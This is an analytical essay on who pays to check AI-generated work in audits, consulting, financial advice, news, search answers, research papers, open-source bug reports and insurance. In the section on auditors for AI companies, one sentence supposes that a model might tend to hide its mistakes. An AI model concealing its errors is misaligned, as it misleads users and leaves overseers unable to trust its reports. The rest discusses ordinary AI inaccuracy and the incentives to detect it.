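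Auditors test samples of entries and concentrate on amounts large enough to affect an investor's decision, so an AI system could misclassify thousands of small expenses without anyone noticing. Leaving small errors unchecked is often sensible under the break-even rule, but it becomes risky when the same mistake recurs, since 20,000 errors of $50 add up to $1 million. An auditor who assumes that mistakes are random, as a tired clerk's might be, could test too few entries to detect a systematic one.

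Auditors also use AI. Britain's Financial Reporting Council, which regulates audit firms, reported in 2025 that the six largest firms did not formally measure how their automated tools affected audit quality. A firm can easily count the hours a tool saves, but it has to repeat some of the work by hand, as the engineers did in Gujarat, to find out whether the tool misses errors.

Companies can reasonably ask for lower audit fees if AI makes audits cheaper. For example, if an audit takes 1,000 hours at $200 an hour and an AI tool saves 300 of them by matching invoices to payments, an honest auditor could cut the fee from $200,000 to $140,000 and do the same work. If the company bargains the fee down to $100,000, the auditor has to cut another 200 hours, perhaps from questioning the managers' estimates of which customers will pay, but investors still see the same signed opinion.

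The low prices in Gujarat are a warning here. Plants wanted the report and had no use for an accurate measurement, so competition among auditors pushed the price below the cost of measuring. Companies that depend on investors have a reason to want credible audits that Gujarat's plants lacked, because doubtful accounts make capital more expensive. Audit committees, the board members who choose the auditor, can also refuse a cheap offer. But investors should worry if the fee falls faster than AI reduces the hours of work, and they would need to know both the fee and the hours to tell.

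Checking AI entries in accounts mostly means testing records, which can be fast. Estimates are harder to check. In Gujarat an engineer could repeat a reading within two weeks, but repeating a forecast of loan losses would not show whether it was right. An outside expert can only judge whether the assumptions are reasonable, then wait for the actual losses. Paying auditors for accuracy would work well for invoices but badly for forecasts, where it might even reward auditors who avoid difficult judgements.

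### Internal analysis and consultants' reports

A company that uses AI to analyse its own investments bears most of the loss from an error. It doesn't need to convince outsiders, so a check by its own staff, who already know the data, is usually enough. The finance director in the opening example falls into this group. But the person who asks for the analysis often wants a particular answer. A manager who has spent six months on a takeover may not welcome hearing from a junior analyst that the debt figure is wrong.

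Two American bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, addressed a version of this problem in guidance from 2011. They told banks to subject their models to "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people who know the subject, have enough influence to get changes made and are separate enough from the developers to speak freely. These people can be bank employees, as long as their bonuses and promotions don't depend on approving the model.

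The 2011 guidance defined a model as a quantitative method for turning data into quantitative estimates. That definition clearly covers a program that scores loan applicants, but it doesn't easily fit a chatbot that drafts a memo about an applicant. Applying such rules to generative AI would help banks learn its error rate, but validation audits the system rather than individual memos, so a loan officer would still have to decide how closely to read each one.

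Analysis bought from a consulting firm can also go unchecked, because the client assumes the firm has checked it and the firm may assume the client will read only the summary. In 2025 Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that a Deloitte report on Australia's welfare system cited publications that didn't exist. The government department that commissioned the report had already published it. Deloitte refunded the last instalment of a contract worth about A$440,000.

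Rudge found the errors because he knew the field, and nobody had hired him to look. Most consulting reports never reach someone like him, because clients keep them private. Invented references are also among the easiest errors to find. If a private report has real references but a careless market forecast, the client may blame the economy when the forecast fails.

A client could protect itself by paying someone else to test a few of the report's claims. On a contract of this size, ten hours at A$300 an hour would add less than 1% to the cost. But a manager who commissioned the report to justify a decision the organisation had already made would not welcome a second firm's doubts.

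### Financial advice to individuals

Someone who asks an AI system where to invest their savings bears the whole loss from bad advice but may never be able to detect it. Suppose a person puts $50,000 into a fund that charges 1.5% a year when an equally good one charges 0.5%. If investments grow by 6% a year before fees, the mistake costs about $25,000 over 20 years. But share returns can easily be 15 percentage points above or below expectations in a typical year. Over 20 years, swings of that size can shift the average yearly return by about 3.4 points in either direction, more than enough to hide a one-point difference in fees from someone who looks only at the account balance.

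An hour with an independent adviser would be well worth $300 here if it corrected the mistake. The person could also read the two funds' fees for free in a few minutes, but they would have to know to check them, and someone who knows that probably didn't need the advice.

Judging whether an investment suits the customer is harder still. A retiree and a 25-year-old can receive the same correct description of a fund that only one of them should buy. The checker has to know the customer's debts, plans and tolerance for losses, so checking takes nearly as long as giving the advice, and r, the checking ratio, is close to one.

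A licensed advice firm has a reason to check some of its AI-drafted recommendations, because customers can complain and the authorities can take away its licence. It will probably spend most on wealthy customers, whose losses are large and who can afford lawyers. If 2% of recommendations contain a serious mistake that costs the customer a tenth of their savings, the expected loss is $4,000 for someone with $2 million and $40 for someone with $20,000. A half-hour review at $150 is worthwhile only for the wealthier customer, even if the firm bears every customer's loss in full.

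For small savers, it would make more sense to check the rules the AI follows, such as a requirement to compare fees in every recommendation. An expert could then protect thousands of customers from the same mistake with one day's work. Someone who uses a general chatbot has no advice firm to do this, and probably nobody will pay to review the answer, as with health advice.

Conflicts of interest can make a check worthless in this market. If a fund company pays an AI adviser for each sale, the company profits from an error that sends customers to its expensive fund, so it would have little reason to hire a checker who looks for that error. Customers can avoid the conflict by paying the checker directly, but they are the least able to tell whether the checking was any good.

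### Whether firms will check in-house or buy the checking

Firms will mostly do their own checking when they want to get a decision right, and pay outsiders to do it when they need someone else to believe the result. A company's staff can usually find an error faster than an outsider who has to learn how the company works. But lenders, investors and some insurers have no reason to accept the word of a company's own employees, however carefully those employees checked.

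Internal and outside checks can be combined at a reasonable cost. A bank that uses AI to write 10,000 credit memos a year might have its staff spend 20 minutes checking each one, or about 3,300 hours in total. An outside firm could pick 200 finished memos at random and spend an hour on each, adding 200 hours, or 6%. If it found serious errors in ten of them, the rate across all 10,000 would probably be between 2% and 9%. The bank would learn how well its own checkers work, and outsiders would have a figure that didn't come from the bank.

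This is close to the back-checks in Gujarat, with the bank's staff in place of the auditors. It has the same weak point, since the bank would hire the outside firm. The bank should at least not choose the 200 memos. It would be better still if the bank couldn't replace the firm for finding too much, perhaps because a lender or regulator had appointed it for several years.

Assigning checkers at random every year would be wasteful where they need a lot of time to learn a client's complicated finances, so Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in those cases. An assigned auditor may also know the business less well and find fewer problems. Suppose a company's chosen auditor would find 60% of problems and report half of them, so that investors learn of 30%. If an assigned auditor finds 40% and reports 90% of those, investors learn of 36%. If the assigned auditor finds only 30%, they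 learn of 27% and are worse off.

Smaller firms will have less choice. A company with three people in its finance team can't have one prepare AI work, another check it and a third supervise the check while they also do their ordinary jobs. An outside check would solve this, but as with audits, the fixed cost is large compared with what a small firm stands to save. A shared service, in which one checker samples the work of many small firms, would cost each firm less. By DeAngelo's argument, having many clients should also make the checker less afraid of losing any one of them.

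### The auditors that AI companies are about to hire

The leading AI companies are about to choose their own examiners. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord at the White House that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

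In early December they agreed on deadlines. Each company should set up its own safety team and hire an outside auditor by December 31, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will aim to have an independent committee of each board meet by then to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

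These audits will examine systems, so they won't establish whether a particular brief, note or memo is right. They could still matter to people who rely on AI work, for instance if an auditor found that a model tends to hide its mistakes. The Gujarat experiment suggests asking who selects the auditor, who pays, whether anyone repeats part of the work and whether the auditor's pay depends on accuracy. Under the published commitments, each company hires its own auditor, and the commitments don't provide for a common fund, back-checks or pay tied to accuracy.

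DeAngelo's argument is only partly reassuring here. A specialist that audits only these companies could have at most six clients, and in the earlier example an auditor needed more than ten for honesty to be profitable. A large accounting firm has thousands of other clients who might leave after a scandal, so it has a stronger reason to report problems. But it may be less able to find them, since few accountants know how to test an advanced AI model.

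Each company may reasonably want to keep a stranger away from its trade secrets. It also has a reason to choose an auditor with a reputation for toughness, who would be more persuasive to customers and investors, just as Jensen and Meckling's owner gains from a convincing guarantee. But this incentive works only if outsiders can tell a tough auditor from a lenient one, and they will find that difficult in the first year or two because there are no past audits of this kind to compare.

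Making the audits compulsory wouldn't be enough to fix this. The White House is considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. EY, an accounting firm that could gain business from such a law, describes a draft bill in Congress that would require outside audits of the leading AI developers. Gujarat's audits were compulsory too, and plants that failed to submit one could lose their water and electricity. The plants complied by buying cheap reports from auditors they had chosen.

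A government could keep the accord's audits but change who appoints the auditors. The six companies could pay into a common fund, and an agency could assign each company an auditor from a list of qualified firms for, say, three years. A second firm could repeat a random fifth of the tests. Because so few firms are qualified, the second might expect to need the first one's goodwill next time, so the agency would also have to watch for collusion. The companies would probably accept this arrangement more readily before they have hired auditors they like.

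## Work that everyone uses and no one is charged for: public information

Six AI companies can share the cost of an audit because they are few and easy to identify. A free article may have 20,000 readers who don't know each other and each have only a little at stake. All of them would benefit if someone checked the article, but nobody can charge them for it.

Economists call something a *public good* when one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else, and nobody can practically shut out the people who don't pay. Street lighting is a common example, and the accuracy of a free article is another. Suppose a check costs $50 and saves each of the 20,000 readers one cent on average. Together they gain $200, so the check is worth its cost. For an all-or-nothing decision like this, the rule that the economist Paul Samuelson set out in 1954 comes down to

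b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ > k,

where each b is one reader's benefit and k is the cost of the check. But a reader acting alone will pay only if their own benefit is larger than k, and nobody spends $50 to save a cent. Collecting a cent from each reader would cost more than a cent.

Occasionally one reader has enough at stake to pay for verification. An investor about to buy a company's shares might well pay $50 to check its debt figure, but would then have a reason to keep the answer secret.

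The publisher earns the same advertising money whether or not it checks an article for its readers. AI also makes it profitable to publish articles that weren't worth writing by hand. If an article costs $100 to write by hand and earns $30 from advertising, nobody writes it. If AI can write it for $1, the publisher makes $29, but a $50 check would turn that into a $21 loss. Some AI articles will therefore be published only because nobody checks them.

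### Reviewers whose time costs the sender nothing

Some public information does have checkers, such as the scientists who review papers for journals and the volunteers who maintain free software. Anyone can send them work, but each submission they check leaves them less time for the others. Economists call a shared supply like their time a *common-pool resource*, and the classic example is a fishery open to every boat.

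A team can review R submissions a week and has to read each one to judge its quality. If G good and B poor submissions arrive each week, and G + B exceeds R, the team will review an average of R × G/(G + B) good ones. The table shows the results for a team that can review 20 submissions a week.

| Good submissions | Poor submissions | Good ones reviewed | Good ones left waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
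| 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 10 | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| 100 | 0 | 20 | 80 |

When poor submissions multiply, the team finds a fifth as many good ones, although people send as many good ones as before. If AI then improves until every submission is good, the team gets more done than ever, but 80 good submissions still go unread each week.

People send poor submissions because sending them costs so little. If a project pays $500 for a valid report, a report with a 1% chance of being valid is worth an average of $5 to its sender, which is too little to justify ten hours of work but enough to justify $1 of AI use. If reviewing the report takes an expert two hours at $100 an hour, the project spends $200 on a report that earns its sender $4 on average. A $10 deposit, returned if the report is valid, would make such reports unprofitable but barely affect someone whose report has an even chance of being valid.

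### News and web articles

In the summer of 2025, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues ran about 186,500 articles from 1,528 American newspapers through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text (*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, 2025). Pangram flagged 9.1% of the articles as partly or wholly AI-written. The share was 1.7% at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. It also varied by owner, from under 1% at Hearst to over 15% at Boone Newsmedia.

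Readers can seldom tell when an article was written with AI. The researchers checked 200 articles flagged for AI use by hand and found that only seven disclosed it. Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI use.

Russell and colleagues also found invented claims in 41% of the articles that Pangram labelled as AI-generated, 8.2 times the rate for human-written news (which works out to about 5%). Some of the researchers work for Pangram's maker. Newspapers that rely on AI may also have fewer editors, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of AI. Models have improved since then. But the articles had already been published, so whatever checking the newspapers did had missed these claims.

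In May 2025, the Chicago Sun-Times printed a summer reading list in which ten of the fifteen books didn't exist. A freelancer had used AI to write the list for a company that supplied the section to newspapers, and nobody at the company or the paper had checked it. Readers noticed quickly because anyone can look up a book, but a wrong figure in a report on a council's budget could easily go unnoticed for years.

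Online platforms don't pay extra for checked work either. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* notes that YouTube says disclosing AI use doesn't limit a video's audience or earnings, and Spotify says it doesn't rank music lower for responsible disclosure. These policies are defensible, since a penalty would encourage people to hide their use of AI. But someone who can make 50 unchecked videos in the time it takes to make five checked ones will earn ten times as much if each gets the same number of views.

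### Accuracy behind a paywall

People do pay for accuracy when the seller can exclude those who don't pay, and financial data services are the clearest example. If 1,000 traders each pay $2,000 a year for a feed of company figures, the supplier has $2 million a year to spend. Its customers will soon notice a wrong figure because they trade on it and compare it with other feeds. The facts are also most valuable in the first minutes, before they can leak. Economists call such a feed a *club good* because subscribers can share it without using it up, but the seller can keep others from using it.

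Subscription newspapers are a weaker case. A fact-checker who costs $80,000 a year adds eight cents to the annual cost of each subscription at a paper with a million subscribers and $16 at one with 5,000, so large papers can afford much more checking than small ones. Russell and colleagues' figures fit this pattern, although they measured AI use rather than checking. Pangram flagged AI use in only 0.7% of news articles in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, and in 4.5% of their opinion pieces, many of which were by guest contributors.

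A newspaper can put an article behind a paywall, but it can't stop a free website from repeating the facts within minutes. If the website's AI gets one wrong, the newspaper's fact-checker won't see the error.

### Answers from search engines and chatbots

Google shows AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above some of its search results. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (The Star, 2026) reports a test of these summaries that the start-up Oumi ran for the New York Times, using 4,326 searches. The summaries were right 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had upgraded the model. But they also became harder to check, because the share of correct answers whose links didn't fully support them rose from 37% to 56%. These figures imply that the share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported by their links fell from about 54% to 40%.

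Google objected that the test questions contained errors and didn't resemble real searches. The article's estimate of tens of millions of wrong answers an hour is also too high, because it appears to assume that every search produces an AI summary. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches for *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, and only 13.7% produced a summary. If that share holds for all searches and 9% of summaries are wrong, Google gives about 7 million wrong answers an hour.

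Xu and colleagues split the summaries into 98,020 claims and compared each with the pages it cited. The pages contradicted 4.1% of the claims and didn't address another 7.0%, at least in the text that the researchers could retrieve. These figures look much better than Oumi's, but they count claims instead of whole answers. If an answer makes six claims and each has an 89% chance of support, the cited pages will support all six only about half the time. Medical answers did worse, with *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) estimating that the cited pages supported 57% of the statements it could score, with a plausible range of 45% to 69%. Another fifth of all the statements were factual claims with no citation. Any of these unsupported claims may still be true, but readers can't confirm them by following the links.

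Journalists from public broadcasters also tested chatbots for *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, an October 2025 study led by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC. They judged more than 3,000 answers to questions about the news. According to DW, one of the 22 broadcasters involved, 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem and 20% had major factual errors. The EBU also reports improvement on questions about the BBC's own journalism, where the share of answers with significant problems had fallen from 51% to 37% since an earlier BBC study.

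Chatbots did better than search engines in a more recent test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites (Huo, 2026, *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*). The testers wrote questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread. Chatbots failed to challenge the story in 12 of 180 answers (7%), according to *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). On 18 of 120 search results pages (15%), the relevant links offered only the false version. An unchecked chatbot answer can therefore be better than what the reader would have found by searching.

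Catching other errors takes someone who knows the subject. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, reports on its first ten weeks of asking chatbots the same questions every day. Many answers to the 22 questions it analysed were accurate, but some gave outdated figures as current or applied one UK nation's rules to all four. Jordaan's *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (2026) similarly describes chatbots getting facts right but failing on context and judgement.

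Broadcasters, universities and a charity ran most of these tests. The broadcasters have a stake in the results, since chatbots compete for their audience. All of the tests are system audits. Paying people to check each answer isn't realistic, because a five-minute check by someone paid $30 an hour costs $2.50, and a search may earn only a few cents.

### Whether reputation protects readers

Publishers may lose readers if they make too many mistakes, so they have a reason to check even free articles. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) reports survey evidence that people's trust in an AI answer depends on which news outlets it cites. This suggests that a publisher's reputation still has value. But readers can punish a publisher only for errors they discover and can trace to it.

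AI answers make that harder. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to the links. In the NPR test, Meta's chatbot attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine Le Point, which had never published it. The story came from a video that imitated the magazine. Readers who later learned that the story was false might well have blamed Le Point, and its staff could not have prevented that, however much they checked.

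Publishers also earn less from a good reputation if fewer people visit. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which AI Overviews cut clicks on ordinary search results by 38%. They found display advertising on at least half of the pages that the summaries cite, so publishers often lose money when they lose clicks. Suppose an article brings in $100 and costs $60 to write and $30 to check, which leaves $10. If all its visitors come from search and 38% of them stop coming, it brings in $62. The publisher then loses $28 if it checks the article and makes $2 if it doesn't.

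Meanwhile, people are relying more on chatbots. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) quotes the Reuters Institute's annual survey, in which 10% of respondents used chatbots for news. In the same survey, 37% trusted the news in general, the lowest figure since 2015. A careful publisher has trouble standing out because many readers already doubt every publisher.

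### Fact-checkers lose a paying customer

For several years social media companies paid professional fact-checkers to examine popular claims. In January 2025 Meta, which had been one of the fact-checkers' largest sources of income, announced that it would end its programme in the United States and rely on notes written by users. In June 2025 Google said it would stop highlighting fact-checks in its search results, which would make them harder to find.

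Fact-checkers' work may now reach more people through AI. Abu-Fadel describes research by Morgan Wack and others on how AI models respond to false stories that have little credible coverage. Models rejected 93% of the stories that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed, and 76% of the rest. Fact-checkers may choose stories that are easier to refute, which would explain part of the gap. But if the fact-check accounted for the whole gap, and 100,000 people asked a chatbot about the story, about 17,000 fewer of them would get an answer that failed to reject it. The fact-checker would earn nothing from those answers and might not even get a visit to its website.

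Users' notes cost a platform much less. On X, a note appears under a post only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful. This rule makes it hard for one political side to abuse the system, but notes on divisive subjects may appear late or never as a result. Note writers need evidence to cite, and some of it comes from professional fact-checkers. Notes can spread a correction cheaply once somebody has done the research, but they are a poor substitute for that research.

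### Encyclopedias and their volunteers

Wikipedia is the best example of a community correcting errors cheaply. Its editors are volunteers, and donations pay for most of its running costs. The method works well for popular articles. If one reader in 10,000 notices and fixes a particular error, the error will last about a week in an article with 50,000 views a month and almost 17 years in an article with 50.

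Xu and colleagues cite research which found that AI Overview summaries cut traffic to English Wikipedia articles by about 15%. In the example, a drop of that size would add nearly three years to the wait for the obscure article and make little difference to the popular one. The real effect may be smaller, because people who still click through are probably more interested in the subject and more likely to edit. Over time, though, fewer visitors could mean fewer new volunteers and donors.

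Volunteers also have to sort through AI-written contributions. In August 2025 the English Wikipedia's editors agreed that administrators could delete a page without the usual discussion if it showed plain signs of unreviewed AI writing, such as references that don't exist. Those signs take minutes to confirm, but it takes much longer to check a fluent page whose references are real and don't support its claims. Better AI will produce more pages of that kind.

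Companies that rely on Wikipedia can afford to help support it. The Wikimedia Foundation already sells large companies a faster, more dependable feed of the articles, which anyone can still read for free. They buy it because it saves them trouble, and the money supports the whole site. It pays for servers and staff, but the volunteers who check the articles are still unpaid.

### Research papers

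*Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning* cites a report on 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a leading AI conference. At least 50 contained invented citations that the three to five expert reviewers of each paper had missed. The 300 may not be typical of all submissions, but reviewers have little incentive to check references, because they are mostly unpaid and each can hope that another will do it. If each of four reviewers has a 5% chance of looking up a particular reference, an invented one gets past all four 81% of the time.

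The conference could check each paper's references once, before reviewers see it. If a person using an automatic tool spent five minutes on each paper, checking 10,000 papers would take about 830 hours. A submission fee of a few dollars per paper could pay for that.

A paper can also have real references but contain nothing worth reading. Formulaic papers based on NHANES, a large American health survey whose data anyone can download, test whether one possible cause is associated with one disease. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning* cites research showing that such papers appeared at a steady rate for almost a decade, then increased about 47-fold around the time AI writing tools became widely available. The timing suggests that AI helped, but it doesn't prove that AI wrote them.

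Checking the arithmetic in each paper wouldn't solve this, because a paper can be free of mistakes and still report a coincidence. Someone who pairs 100 possible causes with 50 diseases can run 5,000 tests. If none of the causes has any effect, about 250 of the tests will still pass the usual 5% standard for statistical significance, and each could become its own paper. To spot the problem, a reviewer has to know how many other tests the researchers ran, which the paper may not mention.

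Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, argues that science used to rely on the effort of writing a paper to keep out careless work. AI has removed much of that effort without making checking much easier, and every reader who wants to be sure of a paper has to check it again. Journals and archives are already adapting. In October 2025, the computer science section of arXiv, a free archive of research papers, began requiring survey articles to pass peer review elsewhere first. This reduces the load on arXiv's moderators but shifts the work to other reviewers, some of whom also use AI. Ma cites a report that AI had generated 21% of the reviews at one major AI conference.

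Ma suggests that researchers publish a *blueprint* with each paper, a diagram that links every claim to its evidence and assumptions. If making one takes the author five hours and saves each of 40 readers half an hour, the net saving is 15 hours. But the author loses five hours, and the readers who benefit don't pay for the work, just as they don't pay for the checking that blueprints are meant to make easier. Few authors will bother unless journals or funders insist.

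### Proofs that a machine can check

Some mathematics avoids most of these costs. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, an author writes a proof in such detail that a small program can confirm every step. The author, or an AI, does the extra work once, and anybody can then repeat the check for almost nothing. Readers don't need to trust the author or know whether a person or an AI wrote the proof. Large projects divide a proof into many small pieces, and Ma notes that this lets even people who aren't expert mathematicians help.

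Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended problem. If an AI proves a theorem about all numbers greater than two when the problem concerned all numbers greater than one, Lean will accept the proof, but the original problem will remain open. Reading a one-page statement is still far less work than reading a 200-page proof, so formal proof greatly reduces the amount of checking people have to do.

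Little of this applies to the rest of public information. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but it can't check whether a patient took the medicine or a minister made the speech. Ma's blueprints apply the idea of small, separate pieces to other sciences, with the more modest aim of making arguments easier to inspect.

### What happened to cURL

cURL is a free program for transferring data over the internet. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, puts the number of installations at perhaps 30 billion, in phones, cars, televisions and online services. A small team maintains it, and from 2019 it paid people who reported security flaws.

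In 2025, AI-written reports to curl began to describe flaws that didn't exist. Only about 5% of all reports that year were valid, according to *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning*. The project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026, as Stenberg announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). A month later, *curl security moves again* (2026) announced the project's return to the reporting platform HackerOne, still without rewards.

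The reports then became more accurate. By April the share of confirmed flaws was back to around 15%, while the number of reports had doubled again, according to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*. Stenberg (2026) writes in *ignore the slop* that invented reports have practically disappeared since the spring, although every recent report involved AI to some extent. Ending the rewards may have helped, but AI models were also improving quickly, so it is hard to say how much.

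Accurate reports turned out to take more work than invented ones. A maintainer can reject an invented flaw after finding that the function it describes doesn't exist. A real flaw takes hours or even days to assess, according to Stenberg's talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). In *The pressure* (May 2026), he described working longer hours than ever on more than one report a day. The curl team took no reports in July, according to *curl возобновляет приём отчётов об уязвимостях после месячного перерыва* (2026). In October it received about ten a day for a while, according to Stenberg's weekly note of October 24, 2026. At three hours each, ten reports would take nearly four people a full working day.

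The curl team now handles minor flaws in public so that outsiders can help, although this also shows the flaws to attackers before there is a fix. The team can't ignore these flaws, because if it refuses to list a real one in the international register of vulnerabilities, somebody else can appeal and have it listed (Stenberg, 2026, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*).

In November, Anthropic ran a free scan and sent the curl team 45 supposed security flaws. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that five were real security flaws, 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs at all, and one was completely wrong because the suggested fix would have created the flaw it warned about. So 91% of the reports identified a real problem, but only 11% were right to call it a security flaw. Anthropic paid for the search, while the maintainers sorted the reports and did most of the fixing.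 Two weeks later, 11 of the bugs were still open.

The maintainers did ask for the scan, and it improved cURL. But Stenberg notes that AI tends to find problems no user has ever run into, so some of this checking may not be worth doing. Authors are affected too. Newsroom America reported in November that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had stopped accepting error reports on his books for now, because AI lets readers send them faster than he can check them.

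cURL survives because some companies buy support contracts, which pay for a few people to work on it full time. The companies get help that their competitors don't, and everyone gets a safer program. Stenberg has asked more of the companies that depend on cURL to contribute but doesn't expect much to change. A budget of $1 million a year would come to one cent for every 300 installations. Yet each company can use cURL whether or not it pays, just like the readers of a free article.

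### Which public information somebody will still check

Public information will be checked mainly where the checking is part of something people can sell, or where a donor or government pays for it. The table gives the most likely result for each kind of information.

| Public information | Who pays for checking | Most likely result |
|---|---|---|
| News in large subscription papers | Subscribers | Editors check most reporting, and guest opinion less |
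| Local news and free websites | Advertisers, indirectly | Little checking, except of claims that could lead to a lawsuit |
| AI answers | AI companies, broadcasters and charities | Tests of the system, and no check of the particular answer |
| Encyclopedia articles | Volunteers, with donors paying for the site | Good on popular subjects, slow on obscure ones |
| Research papers | Universities, through reviewers' time | Automatic checks of references, with close reading of important results |
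| Formal proofs | The author, once | A nearly free check by machine |
| Flaws in free software | Companies that buy support, and volunteers | Quick work on serious flaws in famous programs, and long queues elsewhere |

Lawsuits will protect some people more than others. A publisher that wrongly accuses a wealthy businessman of fraud may have to pay damages, so it has a reason to check the accusation carefully. If it exaggerates the benefits of a vitamin, thousands of readers may each waste $20, but none is likely to sue.

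Governments can fill part of the gap by paying for accurate information at the source. They already fund weather services, statistics offices and, for news, public broadcasters. Weather articles had the highest share of AI use of any subject in Russell and colleagues' data, and they may be among the safest to automate, because a publisher can have a program compare each article with the official forecast. But government funding creates a conflict of interest when the article is about the government.

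Local political news is probably the least likely to be checked. A town of 8,000 people may have one small paper, which uses AI to summarise council meetings. If a summary says that the council rejected a housing plan when it only postponed the vote, residents may miss their last chance to object. The paper has too few subscribers to pay for a fact-checker, and national charities are unlikely to check the story. A chatbot that answers questions about the plan may have no other source to cite.

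## Insurance as a price on unchecked work

An article's readers are too scattered to pay anyone to check it. The clients of a law or accounting firm are scattered too, but the firm usually has liability insurance, so one insurer pays for many of its mistakes. The insurer could charge less to firms that check their AI work, or make checking a condition of cover.

Suppose an accounting firm produces 1,000 AI-drafted reports a year. Twenty contain an error, and two of those lead to claims of $50,000 each. Checking costs $30 per report and catches 80% of the errors. Leaving aside the insurer's own costs, a fair premium is $100,000 a year for a firm that doesn't check and $20,000 for one that does. Checking would cost the firm $30,000 a year and save it $80,000 in premiums.

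An insurer that can't tell which firms check their AI work has to charge them all the same premium. If half of them check, each firm pays $60,000, and a firm that stops checking saves $30,000 without paying a higher premium. Without insurance, that firm would have had to cover the $100,000 itself, so it would have kept checking. Economists call this loss of motivation *moral hazard*.

Insurance is most likely to increase checking at firms that couldn't pay for their own mistakes, because liability alone may not deter them, as Shavell argued. If clients require such a firm to carry insurance, a premium that depends on checking gives it a reason to check.

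Even a perfectly fair premium reflects only the harm that leads to claims. The other 18 errors cost the insurer nothing because nobody sues over them. Comments that the Institute for Law & AI published on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) similarly argue that insurance probably won't make AI companies pay for the harm they cause unless the law also makes them liable.

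### What an insurer needs to know

To set such a premium, an insurer needs data on losses, losses that mostly happen independently, and a way to see who checks.

Insurers have little data for pricing AI errors. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) point out in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that companies don't have to report most of these errors. The systems also change so fast that old claims may be a poor guide to new ones. Lawsuits involving AI rose 137% from 2024 to 2025, according to figures in Carrier Management from Testudo, which sells AI insurance. But most so far concern matters such as copyright, privacy and discrimination, so they are little help in estimating what a wrong figure in a report costs.

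An individual firm's claims record doesn't help much either. If a small firm has a 4% chance of a claim each year when it checks and an 8% chance when it doesn't, 66% of firms that check and 43% of those that don't will get through ten years without a claim.

Ordinary AI mistakes happen independently at different firms, but a fault in a widely used model can affect many firms at once. If an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1% chance of losing $100,000 in a year, and the losses are independent, it will pay between about $8 million and $12 million in most years. If all the firms use one AI model and a single fault hits them together, the insurer still pays an average of $10 million a year, but it pays $1 billion in about one year in 100 and nothing in the others. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 26 insurance products and exclusions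 and found none that covers this kind of combined loss across an insurer's customers. It considers invented AI content insurable because those errors usually happen separately.

Seeing which firms check their AI work is probably the hardest of the three. An insurer can ask, but almost any firm will say it does, and a signature on every draft would support that answer. Engineers' insurers have begun to ask how firms supervise AI-assisted work, according to a survey by NSPE, the American engineers' society, but most underwriters weren't yet factoring AI into decisions about whom to insure and at what price.

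### The exclusions for general liability

Until recently, most insurance policies didn't mention AI, so they covered many AI losses by default. Coverage lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced three optional AI exclusions for commercial general liability policies. These policies mainly cover injuries and property damage that a business causes to others.

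| Form | What it excludes if the loss arises from generative AI | What it leaves covered |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, such as defamation | Losses without a link to generative AI |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only | Bodily injury and property damage, even if AI contributed |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage from products and finished jobs | Losses under other parts of the business's cover |

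By April, W.R. Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had each filed to use these forms or their own equivalents, according to Rosanes (2026) in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*. The evidence doesn't establish that the exclusion is on thousands of policies, because the count behind that headline, which Rosanes (2026) describes in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, covers filings with state regulators. Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, found 4,078 state-level records of generative-AI exclusions by the end of July, 2,369 of them in force. A filing in force lets an insurer add the exclusion to policies in that state, but it doesn't show how many policies have it. Joe Lam of Verisk, ISO's parent company, helped write the forms and told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many insurers were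 adopting them.

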